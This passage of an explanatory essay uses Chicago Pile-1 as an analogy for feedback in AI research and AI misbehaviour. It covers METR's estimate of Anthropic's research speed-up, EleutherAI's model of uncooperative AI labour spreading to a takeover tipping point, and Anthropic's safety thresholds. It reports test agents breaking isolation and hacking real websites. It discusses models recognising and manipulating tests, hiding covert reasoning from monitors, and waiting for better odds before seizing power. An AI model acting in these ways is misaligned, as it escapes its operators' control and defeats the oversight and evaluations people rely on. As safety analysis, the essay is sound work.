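| 10th | 57.1 | 12 | 4.2 |
| All ten | 25 years | 10 years | 6 years |

At r = 1.2, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that an unlimited number would fit into about nine years. Software cannot improve forever, so something outside the formula would have to end the process. The comparison with a pile is weaker when r is below 1, because software keeps improving more and more slowly, while a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out.

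The change as r passes 1 is also gradual. At r = 0.98, each doubling takes 1.4 per cent longer than the last, and at r = 1.02 it takes 1.4 per cent less time. An observer would need to watch many doublings to tell the two apart.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and Daniel Eth compared past improvements in AI software with the growth in research effort behind them. They concluded that r could well be above 1, but that the evidence was not conclusive. A follow-up paper that Davidson co-wrote the same year used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from about 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about 60 per cent as long at the top.

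### What METR measured at Anthropic

Those estimates relied on data from years when people did nearly all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a company where AI already does a good deal of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

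METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

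The published evidence is mostly one graph of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about METR's method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7.

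The shape of the trend is also debatable. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that it also fits a one-off jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A jump from building a bigger model would not recur each year, so this reading lowers METR's estimate, but the steeper slope would still be an acceleration that needs explaining.

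Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders can debate the graph, but they have to trust METR's judgement on much of the rest.

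### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but was substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

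Anthropic's models may have sped up in late 2025 because the company got the benefit of reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did, not because of AI assistance. The pace of Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, as developers turned to reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page of comments begun in 2024) points out that this change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's later speedup was by a similar factor. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the leading models would now be improving at four times the original rate, and they are not.

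Some of METR's findings fit this account. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, and it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But METR was estimating what keeps progress fast *now*, and it had seen internal data that nostalgebraist had not. The next year should help to separate the explanations, because growing help from AI should keep making the trend steeper, whereas a delayed gain from reinforcement learning would leave it at its new slope.

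Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. Researchers use hardware to test ideas as well as to train models. If AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more hardware for testing them. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

One of the equations Tadepalli uses makes software progress proportional to

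(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose software progress is 2.5 times as fast as it was. If research compute has grown no faster than before, labour must have risen by an extra factor of 5.3. If research compute is twice what the old trend would have given, labour need only have risen by an extra factor of 3. The source of the speed-up matters for r, which describes what happens when hardware is fixed, because any part that depended on buying more hardware would not carry over to that case.

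### From a doubled pace to an estimate of r

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's figure to infer how much help researchers must be getting from AI. (A doubled pace is also roughly the threshold for accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy.) Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI ability improves through better software and more training compute, and only software progress has sped up. If the two used to contribute equally, software progress must now be three times as fast for overall progress to double. If compute contributed half as much as software, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

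Better software takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen by a factor of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough final estimate is a tenfold increase, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because METR has found in the past that software developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

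It may seem that a tenfold gain in labour must mean r is above 1. It does not. Let f measure how much of an improvement in software carries through to research effort, so that at f = 0.5, two doublings of software add one doubling of effort. Let the other inputs, people and hardware, keep growing at n doublings a year. If g is the number of software doublings a year, then once the pace is steady

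g = r(fg + n), so g = rn/(1 − rf)

Before AI helped with research, f was zero and the pace was rn. The speed-up is therefore

1/(1 − rf)

This is the formula for the total number of events in a nuclear chain, with rf in place of k. If software now progresses at 2.5 times its old pace, rf = 0.6. That measurement fits r = 1.2 with f = 0.5 and r = 0.75 with f = 0.8 equally well. If AI then took over the research completely, f would rise to 1. Progress would run away in the first case and level off at four times the old pace in the second.

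Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similarly cautious view by splitting the feedback into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In a simplified version, r is the product of the three stages' strengths, so one weak stage can keep r below 1.

Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, since about two years' worth of ordinary progress in ability seems to have brought a very large gain in labour. The third stage also looks a little stronger. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to raise their estimate of the third stage by more, because on their view either some other input grew faster or research became more productive.

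Evidence about the middle stage is limited. Progress sped up while training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in hardware, but gives little evidence for or against a milder bottleneck. The table compares Cotra's square-root rule with one such bottleneck, in which a fifth of the research process consists of waiting for experiments and no amount of labour can shorten the wait.

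| Increase in labour | Software pace, square-root rule | Software pace, a fifth spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 4.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 5.0 times |

Cotra estimates that Anthropic's gain in labour today is tenfold, and at that level the two rules give nearly the same result. They differ substantially only at larger gains, and with fixed hardware the second rule limits progress to five times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, and a bottleneck may take more than a year to appear.

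Davidson also raises the possibility that some of the best new methods work only at larger scales of training, in which case research on fixed hardware could run short of ideas. He thinks the evidence overall favours acceleration, but writes that it "could still go either way". Cotra is more alarmed, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson's caution about r still allows for fast progress, since the formula above gives four times the old pace when r is 0.75.

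### Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

Faster research would be less worrying if AI systems could be trusted to do it. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a model of whether misbehaviour might spread through AI systems that build later ones. Lead author David Johnston divides the systems' work into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Labour is *uncooperative* if a good enough audit, carried out later with better tools, would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce the same behaviour in later systems. The same system can do both kinds of labour on different tasks.

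Four processes determine how much labour is uncooperative. *Leakage* occurs when people or cooperative AI accidentally produce uncooperative AI, for example through a badly designed training task. *Self-propagation* occurs when uncooperative AI produces more uncooperative AI, either deliberately or because new systems inherit data and methods from old ones. *Detection* covers the audits and monitors that find misbehaviour and the corrections that fix some of it. *Evasion* makes misbehaviour harder to find. Uncooperative AI may do this deliberately, but automation also does it unintentionally because larger and faster systems are harder to monitor.

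The share of new labour that is uncooperative is

(1 − share fixed) × (leakage + self-propagation)/total output

In EleutherAI's central figures for today, AI contributes one unit of labour for every five from people, and 5 per cent of the AI labour is uncooperative. People and cooperative AI leak 6.2 per cent of their output into uncooperative labour, which comes to 0.37 units. The existing uncooperative labour reproduces itself at the same rate as the cooperative kind, adding 0.05 units. Developers fix 28 per cent of the 0.42-unit total, leaving 0.30 units out of about 6, or 5 per cent, so the uncooperative share is steady.

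It does not stay there, because AI labour keeps growing and people become a negligible part of the total. They had been diluting the uncooperative labour with mostly cooperative output. In the central case, the uncooperative share climbs until it settles at about 25 per cent. For each unit of AI labour, leakage is then 0.047 and self-propagation is 0.25. Evasion has cut the share that developers fix to about 19 per cent, which leaves 0.24 units out of 0.96. (The total is below 1 because some fixes throw work away.)

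The result closely parallels a nuclear pile below criticality, with leakage as the neutron source and self-propagation as the chain reaction. After fixes, leakage supplies about 4 per cent of output in each round, and each unit of uncooperative labour leads to about 0.84 more. The multiplication formula gives 0.04/(1 − 0.84), or 25 per cent of output. Leakage's share of new uncooperative labour falls from almost nine-tenths today to about a sixth by the end.

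### The tipping point in self-propagation

The 0.84 depends on the amount of uncooperative labour, unlike k in a pile, which is fixed. More uncooperative labour means more evasion, so developers fix a smaller share and the uncooperative labour multiplies faster. The outcome is therefore very sensitive to the rate at which uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. EleutherAI calls this rate k_uu and sets it at 1. Solving the equations for other values of k_uu, with everything else at its central estimate, gives the following long-run shares.

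| k_uu | Uncooperative share of AI labour in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 1.00 | 25% |
| 1.02 | 30% |
| 1.03 | 35% |
| 1.04 | 100% |

A rise of 3 to 4 per cent in k_uu tips the model into complete takeover, with little sign of it in the last safe rows. This tipping point is a fold, the standard type in ecology.

The tipping point is a fold, and a system just past a fold moves extremely slowly, so crossing it is less alarming than it sounds. At k_uu = 1.04, AI labour would have to double well over a hundred times before the share reached 100 per cent, and none of the model's constants could hold for that long. Takeover within a few years would need a considerably higher k_uu, much more leakage, or weaker detection.

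EleutherAI therefore sampled many combinations of the uncertain values instead of using only the central combination. It treats an uncooperative share above 10 per cent as high risk, and 35 per cent of the sampled futures stayed below that threshold. Among those that ended above 20 per cent, the typical one reached 20 per cent when AI was contributing ten times as much labour as people. The fastest tenth reached it at about the time AI's labour equalled people's.

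The point at which the contributions are equal may be close. In the model, it comes when removing the AI would halve the pace of progress. If METR's guesses are right, removing AI from Anthropic would cut the pace there by 40 per cent, from 2 times the old pace to about 1.2 times. EleutherAI had assumed that AI was adding only about 20 per cent to researchers' output.

On the central path, either tripling the monitoring or halving the leakage would keep the uncooperative share below 10 per cent. Fixing known problems faster helps less, since developers would have to fix them about six times as fast to achieve this. Even extremely fast repair would leave the share at about 8 per cent, because developers can't fix misbehaviour they haven't found.

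Watching the rate of detected misbehaviour gives some warning. When AI's contribution equals that of people, the chance of staying in the safe range is 60 per cent if developers see no more misbehaviour than they do today, and 29 per cent if they see more. But for every safe future in the sample, there was an unsafe one whose rate of detected misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe one's indefinitely. A sudden jump in leakage would be easier to notice than a gradual rise, because the new uncooperative labour would need time to develop ways of hiding.

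### The prediction EleutherAI checked and the weaknesses it admits

The model implies that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same AI system, because the system's ability to hide it is fixed while the auditing tools improve. Anthropic publishes a report called a model card with each new AI model, and in it rescores older models with newer versions of Petri, an automated auditing toolkit. EleutherAI compared these results and found that a given model's scores did tend to get worse from one card to the next.

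This supports the idea that audits miss a good deal, but the test is easy to pass, because almost anyone who expected audits to improve would have predicted the same result. Each card also used a different AI model as the judge, and a stricter judge would raise the scores without uncovering anything new. The check doesn't test whether misbehaviour propagates itself, and both the 25 per cent figure and the tipping point depend on that. A better test will be whether detected misbehaviour rises as people do less of the work. The model implies that it should, unless developers put more effort into detection, and that developers should also find AI systems passing misbehaviour on to others.

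EleutherAI acknowledges weaknesses, the most serious of which is that it treats all present misbehaviour as self-propagating, although hardly any of it is. Johnston expects more of it to become self-propagating as AI does more of the work of building AI. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

The model also assumes that leakage and self-propagation stay constant, but in reality both could change as AI becomes more capable. Some kinds of uncooperative behaviour may spread better than others, and those kinds would then come to dominate, raising the average k_uu. Allowing the rates to fluctuate reduced the proportion of safe futures from 35 per cent to between 20 and 29 per cent, because a bad spell can cause permanent damage but a good spell gives no lasting protection.

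Other simplifications could make the outlook too pessimistic or too optimistic. The model has no policy response, so developers carry on as before even when they see misbehaviour rising. It also assumes that they never "correct" cooperative behaviour by mistake. It becomes unreliable once uncooperative labour is a large share of the total, because uncooperative systems might then openly attack the developers' efforts instead of hiding from them. EleutherAI presents the work as a proof of concept for an early-warning system, not a forecast of the most likely future.

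### How these parameters compare with k in 1942

Fermi's team knew the multiplication factor of their lattice only approximately, but well enough to be sure whether it was above or below 1. Nobody can yet estimate the feedback in AI progress or AI misbehaviour well enough to tell which side of 1 it is on.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Plausible range | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| k∞ of the better oxide lattice, 1942 | 1.039 | 1.029 to 1.049 | 1 |
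| r, returns to AI research | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1 |
| k_uu, relative self-propagation | 1 | 0.85 to 1.35 | about 1.04 |

EleutherAI based the range of values it sampled for k_uu on broad arguments, because k_uu has not been measured directly. The threshold in the same row also depends on the model's other values.

The difference comes mainly from what small tests can measure, rather than from effort. Fermi's team had small, safe piles that gave the same k∞ as a large one. The closest equivalent for r would be to measure Davidson's three stages separately while people still do much of the research. A company could give some teams older AI models and others newer ones, and vary how much hardware each team had for experiments. That would show how labour and compute trade off now, but not how they trade off once labour is a hundred times more plentiful, which is where the two rules in the earlier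 table diverge.

For misbehaviour, EleutherAI proposes that developers keep old models, the audits used on them and records of the work they did, then repeat the audits every year with better tools. If the amount of misbehaviour found in an old model eventually stopped rising, that level would be close to the true one, and developers could work out how much the original audit had missed. This would give a more reliable estimate of the uncooperative share and, indirectly, of leakage. The estimates would always be out of date. They would also be of limited help with k_uu, because how well uncooperative AI can spread depends on the best method it discovers, and future systems may discover methods that no existing system could use.

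Fermi also had a quantity that fell steadily to zero as the pile approached criticality. In the formula for AI research, the inverse of the software speed-up equals 1 − rf, so it behaves the same way. It was 1 before AI helped with research. If AI alone has made software progress 2.5 times as fast within a year, it has fallen to 0.4. A straight line through those two points reaches zero in another eight months. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace would put that point between four months and a little over two years away.

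Two points are far too few for a forecast. This countdown also has a limit that Fermi's did not, because f cannot rise any further once AI does all the research. If r is below 1, the curve will therefore flatten out at 1 − r and never reach zero. Repeated measurements could show this flattening, but only with figures for software progress alone. METR saw such estimates at Anthropic, but the company redacted them along with other evidence.

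## Testing AI models step by step

A doubled pace of progress is also one of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's *safety framework*. Each of the leading AI developers publishes a framework like this, and together they are the industry's rules for stepwise testing. Each one sets out which abilities would call for stronger safeguards, how the company will test for them, and what it intends to do when a model has one.

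### Thresholds, early warnings and intervals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers several dangers. A model crosses one threshold if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards for such a model include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on which users get exemptions, and security against theft of the model.

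Testing directly whether a model can help undergraduates build a weapon would be too dangerous, so testers use easier and safer tasks, such as questions about laboratory technique. They choose tasks that a model should be able to do long before it becomes dangerous. A model that fails these tasks presumably can't do the harder one. Success shows only that the model may be close to the dangerous level, so the tasks serve as an early warning.

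Testers also have to repeat the test often enough to catch a model between the warning and the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic set the interval by the control parameter, effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods). It would test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and it wanted a buffer of sixfold growth between the warning and the threshold. If a model fell just short of the warning, its successor could have four times the effective compute by the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. The half rule that reactor crews use when loading fuel would give a smaller step, a factor of about 2.4, which is half of the sixfold distance on the logarithmic scale that suits compute.

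The sixfold buffer was a guess, since nobody had measured how wide it needed to be. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not yet "mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right width. It kept the fourfold interval and the time limit for improvements made after pretraining, but lengthened that limit from three months to six because teams had been prioritizing frequent tests over better ones.

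Anthropic has now dropped the fourfold interval too. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also does a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks.

When reports are due at fixed calendar intervals, the steps between them get larger if progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold if the pace doubles. Over six months, it would grow threefold at the normal pace, which is within the old interval, but ninefold at the doubled pace, which exceeds even the old buffer. Reporting every three months would bring the step at the doubled pace back to threefold. The separate analyses partly compensate for the larger steps, but only if the company notices that a model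 is riskier.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both test their models against capability thresholds. *AI and Biological Risk* describes how OpenAI checks whether its models reach "High" or "Critical" capability. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one. Under its 2024 framework, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute.

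The companies set different thresholds for automated AI research. One of OpenAI's 2025 criteria for its Critical level was progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, whereas Anthropic's criterion is a doubling. Google DeepMind has separate levels for accelerating research and automating it, and FutureSearch reports that the company lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as having reached neither. A company could therefore honestly report that it was below its own threshold even if its pace was well above a competitor's threshold.

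### From a stop to a review

Anthropic's thresholds used to work more like hold points. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold. Otherwise, the company first had to put the required safeguards in place and check that the model did not need stronger ones. Semafor describes the old policy as a binary trigger that committed Anthropic to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

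Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

The regulator takes part in the decision to proceed at a nuclear plant's hold points, but at Anthropic the chief executive and another officer decide, then inform the board. The board must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other companies are already creating. If a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public Risk Report leaves out important information, Anthropic must get an outside review, but the reviewer cannot block the company's decisions.

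### One threshold through 2026

Anthropic has two criteria for automated AI research, and a model that meets either one crosses the threshold. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI ability to improve at twice the normal rate, which it defines as two years' progress in one. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
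- Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In February the company had few ways to measure this, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17 per cent of the staff could disagree, by the exact form of the rule of three, and all 16 could be wrong about what a model can do.

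Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools make research much faster than it would have been without them, but other sources of progress run out and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the definition, since the trend might continue. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

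The Risk Report that followed in August covered models in use on 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less confident private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

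On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing for its public share offering, warning investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company had not designated any current model as over this threshold and was considering policy changes to keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models.

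METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) three days later. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". METR presumably meant the doubling criterion, because the July policy has no separate warning level for automated research, though Anthropic wrote that adding one might be sensible. Cotra went further and concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

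Anthropic could now change its definition again while a model is close to the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to find a way round a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed one. He thinks they have made reasonable decisions so far, but wants a much higher standard for changing a rule that is about to apply. A developer that can redraw a threshold after seeing the measurement loses most of the benefit of setting it beforehand.

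### Recognising a threshold after passing it

Anthropic's doubling criterion concerns a rate, so testers can't check it with measurements from a single moment. If scores normally rise by one point a month and begin to rise by two, the gap between the new scores and the old trend grows by one point a month. Testers who can measure each score only to within three points then need at least three months to be sure of the change, and by then the models have made six months of ordinary progress.

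Reporting also takes time. METR published its view of the July models 113 days after the date the Risk Report covered. At a doubled pace, that is more than seven months of progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which may have added to the delay.

Anthropic could avoid some of this delay by acting on a forecast, because its definition applies if the company *expects* a doubled rate. But "may imminently meet" is weaker than an expectation, and companies have a reason to wait for better evidence when acting is expensive.

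Fermi also confirmed that his pile was critical only after it had passed the threshold, when the rate of rise stayed constant. This was safe because the intensity took about two minutes to double, far longer than the safety rods took to fall. By contrast, AI models now improve substantially in a matter of months, and developers also need months to measure the pace, agree on what it means and put safeguards in place.

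The exact figure of 2 matters less than k = 1 did in Chicago, because AI research does not start to behave differently when its pace doubles. A model that speeds up research by a factor of 1.97 is about as dangerous as one that speeds it up by a factor of 2. A company that plans to start work on safeguards at 2 therefore needs a figure that leaves enough margin to finish them. Anthropic has not published a calculation of that margin.

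### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A weak test can make a strong model look safe, just as rudder pulses failed to set off flutter in an aircraft already flying above its flutter speed. Testers may write poor instructions, allow too few attempts, or leave out tools that a real user would have. Further training can also bring out an ability that the tested version seemed to lack. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic therefore told testers to put in as much effort as they would expect from people trying to misuse the model.

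Testers can also run out of difficult tasks. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from these results. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. By November the problem had grown, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, that testers were finding it harder to measure the abilities that matter for AI research.

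How large a step appears also depends on which ability the testers measure. The August Risk Report describes "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic intended to keep for internal use, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of general ability, or about a month's progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5. Testers who looked only at the general index would have missed what may have been a large step in automated research. The second test has problems too, since Mythos 5 scored lower on it than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, despite doing better on most of METR's tasks.

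### Models that recognise a test

A tester can improve weak instructions, but a model that recognises a test and behaves differently is harder to deal with. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 of every 100 real situations, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. Testers run 1,000 tests and see no misbehaviour. Only the tests that the model did not recognise are evidence of how it would behave in real use.

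| Share of tests recognised | Tests that count | Chance of a clean record | True 95% upper bound on misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 61% | 5.8% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 26% |

The testers would report the bound in the first row whichever row applied. To choose the right row, they have to know how often the model recognises a test, which a model could also hide. Running more tests of the same kind helps only in proportion to the share of tests the model doesn't recognise.

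Developers look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This works only if models cannot do much reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic argues in its August report that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" of this kind, and acknowledges that many of its other conclusions would fail if they did. Its evidence is that models did poorly in tests of reasoning without leaving a trace. Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also be able to hide them in those tests. He accepts Anthropic's conclusion for current models but expects it to become less true.

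Monitoring a model during real work avoids part of this problem because there are fewer signs of a test. Developers can start by letting a small group of employees use the model and monitoring what it does. But the model can cause real harm at this stage because it is already in use.

### Tests that do harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated. Mowshowitz says that most of the damage in the events at OpenAI was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, and that the damage extended to OpenAI's process for training models.

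The break-in prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. It found 141,006 runs in which a model had unintended internet access, and three incidents in which a model had hacked real websites. At that rate of about one incident in 47,000 runs, staff reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding one. In October, after finding further unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

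The frameworks are written as if testing happens before a model can do harm, but these models did harm during the tests. Los Alamos had the same problem when physicists tested plutonium assemblies by hand, and it responded by moving the operators far away. AI developers can also isolate a test, but this makes the test somewhat less informative. Testing a model without internet access doesn't show how it would use the internet, and a simulated internet gives the model another clue that it is being tested. More capable models require both a more convincing simulation and stronger isolation.

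### Before and after an AI can seize power

Better isolation and better tests would not answer one objection. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the period before an AI system could kill everyone and the period after. Developers can run as many experiments as they like in the first period, because everyone survives the failures. But their safety measures must keep working in the second period, when the first failure may kill everyone. The one condition that matters is that the AI can actually take over and knows it, and no experiment in the first period reproduces that.

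They compare this to choosing a dictator. You might make your colleague Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power, but the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers could instead trick a weaker AI into thinking it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick is a different system from one that could see through it. Being told about a weapon is also different from building one and understanding how it works. Researchers might read the AI's internal state and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but the prediction would depend on a theory of AI cognition that nobody had tested under those conditions. The prediction would also have to cover any smarter successors the AI built. Using several AIs to police one another doesn't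 remove the difficulty, because the whole arrangement would have to work the first time.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have a strong theory, as with some space probes. But even an excellent theory can fail outside its tested range. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions in many areas but would have failed for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, and they doubt that a regulator would have stopped a valuable project because of such anomalies.

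*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* uses Fermi as an example of someone who had the theory he needed. It argues that his pile was safe because he understood the chain reaction, knew about delayed neutrons, and stopped where he had planned to. It compares AI developers to people stacking bricks that get mysteriously warmer, and argues that the lack of agreement about where the threshold lies is a reason for more alarm, because it means nobody understands the bricks.

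### Whether gradual progress gives warning

One reply is that the change between the two periods is gradual. An AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance of seizing power will come before one with a 1 in 10 chance, so an early attempt would probably fail and alert everyone.

The argument holds only if AI systems act early as well as improve gradually. Suppose four successive models would have a 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent chance of success. If each model tries as soon as it can, the first attempt has a 99.9 per cent chance of failing and giving developers a warning. If the models instead wait for a 50 per cent chance, the first three do nothing and the fourth succeeds half the time. Developers would see the same gradual rise in ability in both cases.

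The incidents of 2026 give some support to the more hopeful case. The models involved acted on immediate opportunities, in settings where people could find out, rather than waiting for better ones. But a model that was waiting would not have caused an incident, so these incidents cannot show how common waiting is.

Progress is also less smooth than the argument assumes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described "a striking leap" in scores on many tests, though two months later METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend. If models can gain several release cycles' worth of ability at once, as Mowshowitz thinks happened with Mythos Preview, a developer's models could go from failing harmlessly at a task to being dangerously good at it, with little in between.

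### Whether failures in weaker models teach enough

Developers also learn from models that are too weak to do lasting damage. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reports, and changed how it runs tests. Without these failures, it would have remained mistaken about its precautions.

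How much people learn from a failure depends on whether they find its cause. T2 Laboratories changed its recipe after an early runaway reaction and carried on without finding the cause. An AI developer who trains a model until it stops misbehaving in tests could make a similar mistake. The training might remove the tendency to misbehave, or it might teach the model to recognise the tests, and the test results would look the same. To tell which happened, the developer has to know something about what happens inside the model.

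The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that such knowledge can come from experiments. Fermi's predictions depended on measurements from many small piles. AI researchers have a few modest equivalents, such as Howe's forecasts of one ability from a small circuit that forms earlier in training. A science of AI cognition could also grow from many experiments on systems that cannot hurt anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this and still object that the science does not exist yet. Their deeper objection is that such a theory would remain untested in the conditions that matter. That is true of any extrapolation, including Fermi's, so it does not by itself rule out every new step. But it does justify a high standard when the step could kill everyone. At the least, the theory should have predicted results well outside the range researchers used to build it, and someone should have looked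 hard for reasons the next step is different.

### What each side can take from the pile

Yudkowsky and Soares give Fermi's theory too much credit. The sphere his team planned would have gone past prompt criticality with the cadmium out, and they stopped before completing it because of measurements they took as the pile grew. The team also had more ordinary safety equipment than the essay suggests, including automatic rods and cadmium strips.

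The essay also exaggerates by placing a nuclear explosion just 0.65 per cent beyond criticality. Past that point, called prompt criticality, a pile's power rises too fast to control, and the pile could destroy itself. But a bomb needs a much larger excess of neutrons and a design that holds the material together long enough. The plutonium core at Los Alamos went past prompt criticality twice without exploding.

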